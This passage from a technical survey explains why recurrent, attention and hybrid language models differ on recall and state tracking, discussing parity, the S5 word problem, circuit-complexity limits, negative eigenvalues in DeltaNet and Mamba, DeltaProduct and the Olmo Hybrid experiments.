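Pure recurrent models show that recurrent layers can learn retrieval to a degree. Llamba-8B's MMLU score is one example. Another is the KDA model that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained with extra recall practice, which found a hidden number almost every time at two of three text lengths. Neither result shows that recurrent layers could match attention, especially on long texts, where the limit on state size applies.

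A fairer test would let a hybrid's recurrent layers adapt to working without attention. Researchers could remove the attention layers, fine-tune the remaining layers on recall, and compare the result with a pure recurrent model that has the same state size and training. They could also switch attention off at random during pretraining, so that the recurrent layers have to retrieve some of the time. If the hybrids could then retrieve without attention, the 0% scores would reflect how they were trained.

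A small classifier trained to read the needle's content from the recurrent state could show whether the recurrent layers failed to store it or stored it but could not retrieve it. Disabling recurrent layers one at a time while leaving attention intact would test whether they help the attention layers retrieve. If the model then attended to the wrong tokens, the recurrent layers would be doing the binding that the attention layers use for retrieval.

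## State tracking: where the limits of attention and recurrence differ

Hybrid models lose their recall without attention, but it is less clear what their recurrent layers contribute besides saving memory. They may help with state tracking, which means following something that any token can change. Recall requires keeping many independent facts, whereas state tracking requires applying many changes to a single fact in the right order.

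### Parity and shuffles

The simplest example is parity. The model reads zeros and ones and reports after each token whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For 1 1 0 1, the answers are 1, 0, 0, 1. Each 1 flips the answer and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

A harder example is a series of shuffles. Five objects lie in a row, and the text describes a sequence of swaps:

| Step | Row |
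|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Reversing the order of the first two swaps would leave the row as E D A B C, so order matters, unlike in parity. In the general version, each token stands for one of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the model has to output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements S5 and the task the S5 word problem.

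Both tasks need very little memory because past tokens matter only through their combined effect. Parity takes one bit, and the 120 arrangements fit into seven bits however many shuffles the text contains. By the counting argument, recalling 1,000 pairs takes about 12,000 bits if each value has 4,096 possibilities.

A nonlinear recurrent network such as an LSTM can work with this small state. It applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, so it can implement a lookup table from each pair of current state and token to the next state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a classic construction of this kind to show that one such layer can solve S5 at any length.

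### Why a fixed number of attention layers is probably too few

Attention can't look up the current row because no single token in the text contains it, so the model has to combine all the shuffles. It could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. If each layer performs one round, longer texts need more layers, but a trained Transformer has a fixed number.

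Some tasks have a shortcut. In parity, token order doesn't matter, so a model can count all the ones at once and check whether the count is odd. Complexity theorists describe such shortcuts with threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length.

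S5 probably lies outside TC⁰. Barrington proved in 1989 that it is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ contained S5, it would therefore contain all of NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and the claim that Transformers can't solve S5 depends on it. Shuffles of four objects have a shortcut because they break down into a few steps in which order doesn't matter, and five is the smallest number of objects for which this fails.

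The limit applies to Transformers that must handle texts of any length in a single pass. A given Transformer may still handle short sequences, and one that writes out the row after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle per step.

### S4 and Mamba under the same limit

Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba has the same limit as attention on this task, even though it updates a state token by token. Their proof starts from the unrolled form of the recurrence, the same sum over earlier inputs that makes Mamba resemble attention. Each input in this sum is multiplied by the A matrices of all the steps since. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can add up a long list of numbers, so the proof only has to show that they can also compute the product of the A matrices. In S4, an earlier state-space model, A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends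 on the token but is diagonal, so the product reduces to separate products of ordinary numbers. Circuits in TC⁰ can compute both. A fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers therefore can't solve S5 at every length, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

The proof assumes that the unrolled sum and the step-by-step recurrence give the same result. This is true for exact numbers, but rounding can make the results differ, and Merrill and colleagues assume the difference is negligible. Mamba's nonlinear functions don't help, because they act on a layer's inputs and outputs and never on the state as it passes from one token to the next.

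Merrill and colleagues also tested how many layers a model needs in practice. They used three sets of 60 operations, so that the tasks had the same number of possible answers. The first was A5, the even permutations in S5, which is as hard as S5. The second was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. The third was A4 × Z5, where order matters but a shortcut exists.

One-layer nonlinear recurrent networks solved all three tasks at every length tested, up to about 20 tokens. On A5 and A4 × Z5, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The theory doesn't explain the A4 × Z5 result, because that task is in TC⁰. Either these architectures can't express a constant-depth solution or training doesn't find it. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba on both tasks, and often more, so recurrence may help somewhat in practice even when it doesn't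 remove the limit.

The result matters for language models to the extent that ordinary tasks contain S5. Merrill and colleagues show that chess does if the text records each move only by its starting and target squares, because a series of moves can then encode any shuffle of five pieces. So does a story in which five people keep trading coins. The difficulty depends on how the story is worded, however, and at least one published test of whether models can follow objects through a story isn't hard in this sense.

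Merrill and colleagues found that S4 gains the missing state-tracking ability if its A matrix is full and depends on the input token. The order of multiplication then matters, as it does in shuffling, and one layer of this kind learned all three tasks. But using a full matrix for every token requires a lot of computation, and they left open whether such models are practical.

### From erasing to reflecting

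DeltaNet uses a matrix that depends on the token, isn't diagonal, and takes less compute to apply. The delta rule multiplies the old memory by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a key of length one. This leaves everything perpendicular to k unchanged and multiplies whatever lies along k by 1 − β. The factor 1 − β is an eigenvalue, the number by which a matrix scales a direction that it doesn't turn.

- At β = 0 the eigenvalue is 1, and the memory stays as it is.
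- At β = 1 it is 0, and the layer erases what it has stored under k.
- At β = 2 it is −1, and the layer flips the sign of what it has stored under k. This is a reflection, and a second one undoes it.

DeltaNet normally keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can erase but not reflect. To see why parity needs a reflection, suppose that the memory holds a single number s under one key and that every 1 in the text writes the value ½ there. The delta rule gives

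$$s_t=s_{t-1}+\beta_t\left(\tfrac12-s_{t-1}\right)$$

With β = 2, the correction is twice the error, so s overshoots ½ and lands equally far on the other side. It goes from 0 to 1 and from 1 back to 0. If zeros in the text get β = 0, the memory always contains the parity:

| Token | Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stored number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 0.5, a series of ones instead produces 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching ½. Rounding eventually makes all later steps identical, while the correct answer keeps alternating. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, with numbers of fixed precision, a linear recurrent model can solve parity at every length only if some layer's matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Sarrof and colleagues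 had already shown this for diagonal models such as Mamba.

This limit doesn't depend on the assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹. Parity lies inside TC⁰, so Merrill and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule it out for Mamba. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem does, because it assumes fixed precision. A plain sum could count the ones if its precision grew with the length of the text, but the network would then have to learn to tell odd counts from even counts.

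The proof of this theorem uses a string of all ones. Parity on that string depends only on the position, so a fixed layer that flips at every token can compute it. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) points out that the proof no longer applies once such a layer is added to an ordinary Mamba. As its title indicates, the paper argues that parity requires input dependence and negative eigenvalues together, so that the flip can depend on the token.

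Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] by doubling β in DeltaNet and replacing each decay factor s with 2s − 1 in Mamba. Neither change adds computation. They trained the models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect. In modular arithmetic, the model evaluates a sum or product and keeps only the remainder after a division.

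| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets | Modular arithmetic, with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

With negative eigenvalues, both Mamba and DeltaNet learned parity, but only DeltaNet also learned modular arithmetic without brackets. Mamba's state-transition matrix is diagonal, and Grazzi and colleagues prove that a model with a real diagonal matrix can't count modulo 3, even with negative entries. The Transformer failed on parity although the task has a shortcut. One likely reason is that attention computes averages. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, 500 ones give an average of 0.500 and 501 give 0.501, and this difference shrinks as the sequence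 gets longer.

### Several reflections per token

A reflection can also swap two entries. Let the state be (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and let k be (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) divided by √2. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ swaps the first and third entries, giving (3, 2, 1, 4, 5). A single DeltaNet layer can therefore track any series of swaps. Any rearrangement of five objects can be made with at most four swaps, so a token that stands for an arbitrary element of S5 may need four reflections.

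Grazzi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When every token was a swap or left the row unchanged, one DeltaNet layer with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while five ordinary DeltaNet layers worked only slightly past the training length. When a token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, no model got whole sequences right even at 30 tokens, fewer than the 32 used in training. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens gave each layer four updates per rearrangement, and a five-layer DeltaNet worked well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements.

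*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) applies the delta rule several times per token within a layer, computing a separate key, value and strength for each update. Two reflections in a row rotate the state by twice the angle between their keys. Keys 60 degrees apart therefore rotate it by 120 degrees, which returns it to its starting point after three tokens and lets the layer count modulo 3. The running time of the recurrence grows in proportion to the number of updates per token.

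One-layer models trained on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested on up to 512 needed two updates per token for rearrangements of three objects and four for S5, as the theory predicts. They needed only two for A5 and for rearrangements of four objects, although the general theorem suggests four and three, respectively. Both sets correspond to rotations in three-dimensional space, and any such rotation can be made from two reflections.

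Siems and colleagues then checked whether a trained model used this correspondence. They recorded both strengths for all 24 rearrangements of four objects. In one head, both strengths were close to 2 for every rearrangement, so both updates were approximately reflections. Three directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in that head's keys, as expected for rotations in three dimensions. These measurements are stronger evidence of a particular algorithm than accuracy alone, because the theory predicted both the strengths and the dimension.

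Adding layers worked less well than adding updates. Siems and colleagues proved that two DeltaNet layers can track rearrangements of three objects. In their construction, the first layer keeps parities that the second uses to choose a reflection. But two-layer models did poorly on this task in training, and three layers were needed. Models without negative eigenvalues failed even at the training length, regardless of the number of updates.

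RWKV-7's transition matrix combines a diagonal decay with a term that erases along a key. Since the matrix isn't diagonal, Merrill and colleagues' proof for Mamba doesn't cover it. Whether RWKV-7 can reflect its state depends on the range of its erasing strengths. If the decay factors are 1 and the key k has length one, the only eigenvalue that can differ from 1 is 1 − Σaᵢkᵢ². It is negative only if the average of the strengths a, weighted by the squared entries of k, exceeds 1. A version whose strengths stay below 1 can erase selectively but can't flip a sign in this way.

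### Tasks that favour one architecture or the other

The S5 limit applies to Mamba as well as attention, so it doesn't separate recurrence from attention in general. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) compares how large each architecture must be to do the same task on inputs of a given length. It allows the recurrent models to use any update rule, including a nonlinear one.

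| Task | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Index lookup: return the token at a given position | Grows in proportion to N | Grows with log N, one layer |
| Nearest neighbour, which includes associative recall | Grows in proportion to N | Grows with log N, two layers |
| String equality: decide whether two strings are the same | Grows in proportion to N | Proportional to N with one layer, log N with two |
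| Bounded Dyck: check brackets with limited nesting | Constant | Proportional to N with one layer |

The lower bound for index lookup comes from the same kind of argument as the limits on recall. A recurrent state with p bits per number needs at least N/p numbers for N tokens, or 128 numbers of 32 bits for 4,096 tokens. The Transformer solves the task by giving each position a vector nearly perpendicular to the others and using the requested position's vector as the query. The matching score is at least ¾ and all others are at most ¼, so multiplying the scores by about 19 is enough to put three quarters of the attention weight on the right one of 4,096 tokens.

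Bounded Dyck languages consist of strings of correctly matched brackets whose nesting never exceeds a fixed depth. A recurrent model only has to remember which brackets are still open. With two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of three, there are 15 possible lists of open brackets, plus one state for strings that already contain an error, so four bits of memory are enough for strings of any length.

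To show that one attention layer needs far more, Bhattamishra and colleagues divide the input between Alice and Bob, as in Wen and colleagues' proof. Attention outputs a ratio of two sums, so each person can compute part of both sums and send it to the other. If the layer is small, this takes little communication, however the tokens are divided. Suppose the string is a series of pairs like [ ], with Alice holding the odd positions and Bob the even ones. The brackets match only if each of Bob's closing brackets fits Alice's opening bracket before it. In general, the two can't check this without exchanging about one bit per pair, so the layer has to grow with the string.

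Unlike the limit on S5, this separation does not depend on an unproved assumption, but it applies only to a single attention layer. Two-layer Transformers can handle bounded nesting.

### One update rule for both tasks

DeltaNet already recalls fairly well, and doubling β lets it track swaps well too, but Grazzi and colleagues suspect a fundamental trade-off between recall and state tracking. One possible source is that a reflection moves every stored value whose key overlaps with its own. In the earlier example with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), erasing along k₂ left 0.64v₁ for a query of k₁. Reflecting along k₂ would leave only 0.28v₁. The reflection loses no information, since repeating it restores v₁, but v₁ is no longer stored under k₁.

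Recall requires later tokens to leave stored pairs unchanged, while tracking requires them to change the state. A layer can do both by using different heads for each. A permutation in S5 takes only seven bits to store, so one small head could track the shuffles while the others store pairs. In Siems and colleagues' model, only one head has strengths near 2, which suggests that heads can specialize in this way.

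Experiments on language models have shown no clear sign of a trade-off so far. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet and Mamba on 100 billion tokens of web text with each range of eigenvalues and ran three recall-heavy tests on them. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for the range 0 to 1 and then for −1 to 1.

| Model | SWDE | SQuAD | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340 million parameters | 35.2 → 37.2 | 28.7 → 33.1 | 11.8 → 6.6 |
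| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 49.1 → 48.8 | 35.1 → 33.9 | 8.6 → 12.3 |
| Mamba, 370 million | 21.6 → 20.9 | 27.7 → 24.8 | 2.8 → 2.5 |

On all three tests, DeltaNet's changes reverse direction with model size, so they look more like noise than real harm. Mamba got slightly worse on all three. On code and mathematics, the wider range lowered DeltaNet's perplexity, as Grazzi and colleagues had expected for tasks that involve state tracking, but it raised Mamba's. The wider range also conflicts with a numerical technique in Mamba-2 and GLA, which multiply long series of decay factors by adding their logarithms and so need positive factors.

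Boesch and Wee tested whether the short convolution, which had greatly improved recall in their small models, harms state tracking. They trained Gated DeltaNet on S5 with and without it, using a width of 128, ten seeds, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 rearrangements. The convolution significantly improved accuracy at every length. At four rearrangements, accuracy was 0.524 with the convolution and 0.389 without it. At 16, it was 0.087 with and 0.071 without, where guessing gives 0.008. RWKV-7 also did better with a convolution at 8 and 16 rearrangements, the only lengths they tested for it.

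These scores show that the convolution does no harm, but they are weak evidence that the models tracked anything over 16 steps. The first answer in each sequence is the same as the first rearrangement. If the score is an average over all 16 answers, a model that copies the first one and guesses the rest scores 0.070, almost exactly the result without the convolution. Boesch and Wee also kept β between 0 and 1, so their layers could not perform reflections. The experiment therefore can't test for a conflict between recall and the kind of update that S5 needs. A more direct test would give a layer with β up to 2 a text containing both a list of pairs and a series of shuffles. It would then measure whether the layer recalls fewer pairs when the series is longer.

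### Combining the two kinds of layer

A hybrid can track state in a recurrent layer and recall information with an attention layer. Suppose a text assigns random numbers to 1,000 names, places five of the names in five boxes, and describes many shuffles of the boxes. The task is to give the number assigned to the name in box 3. A recurrent layer with enough reflections per token can track the boxes with a few bits of state, and an attention layer can then look up the number. A purely recurrent model fails once the list of names outgrows its state. Assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a Transformer of fixed depth fails once there are enough shuffles.

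Running a program is similar, because a model has to track changing variables and also look up values from far back in the code. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Olmo Hybrid* that hybrids can express tasks of this kind, including code execution, that neither Transformers nor linear recurrent models can express alone. They also argue that this expressive power should let hybrids learn more efficiently as they grow.

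To test the idea at scale, they trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters that closely resembles Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer. The hybrid has Gated DeltaNet layers in place of Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, which attend only to recent tokens. It outperformed Olmo 3 on standard evaluations both after pretraining and during the next stage of training.

The comparison is unusually well controlled for models of this size, but it doesn't show that state tracking caused the improvement. Gated DeltaNet also carries information from beyond the sliding window, which could improve predictions without any tracking. Training the same hybrid with β limited to 1 and again with β up to 2 would help separate the two explanations, since both versions could carry distant information but only the second could apply reflections to its state.
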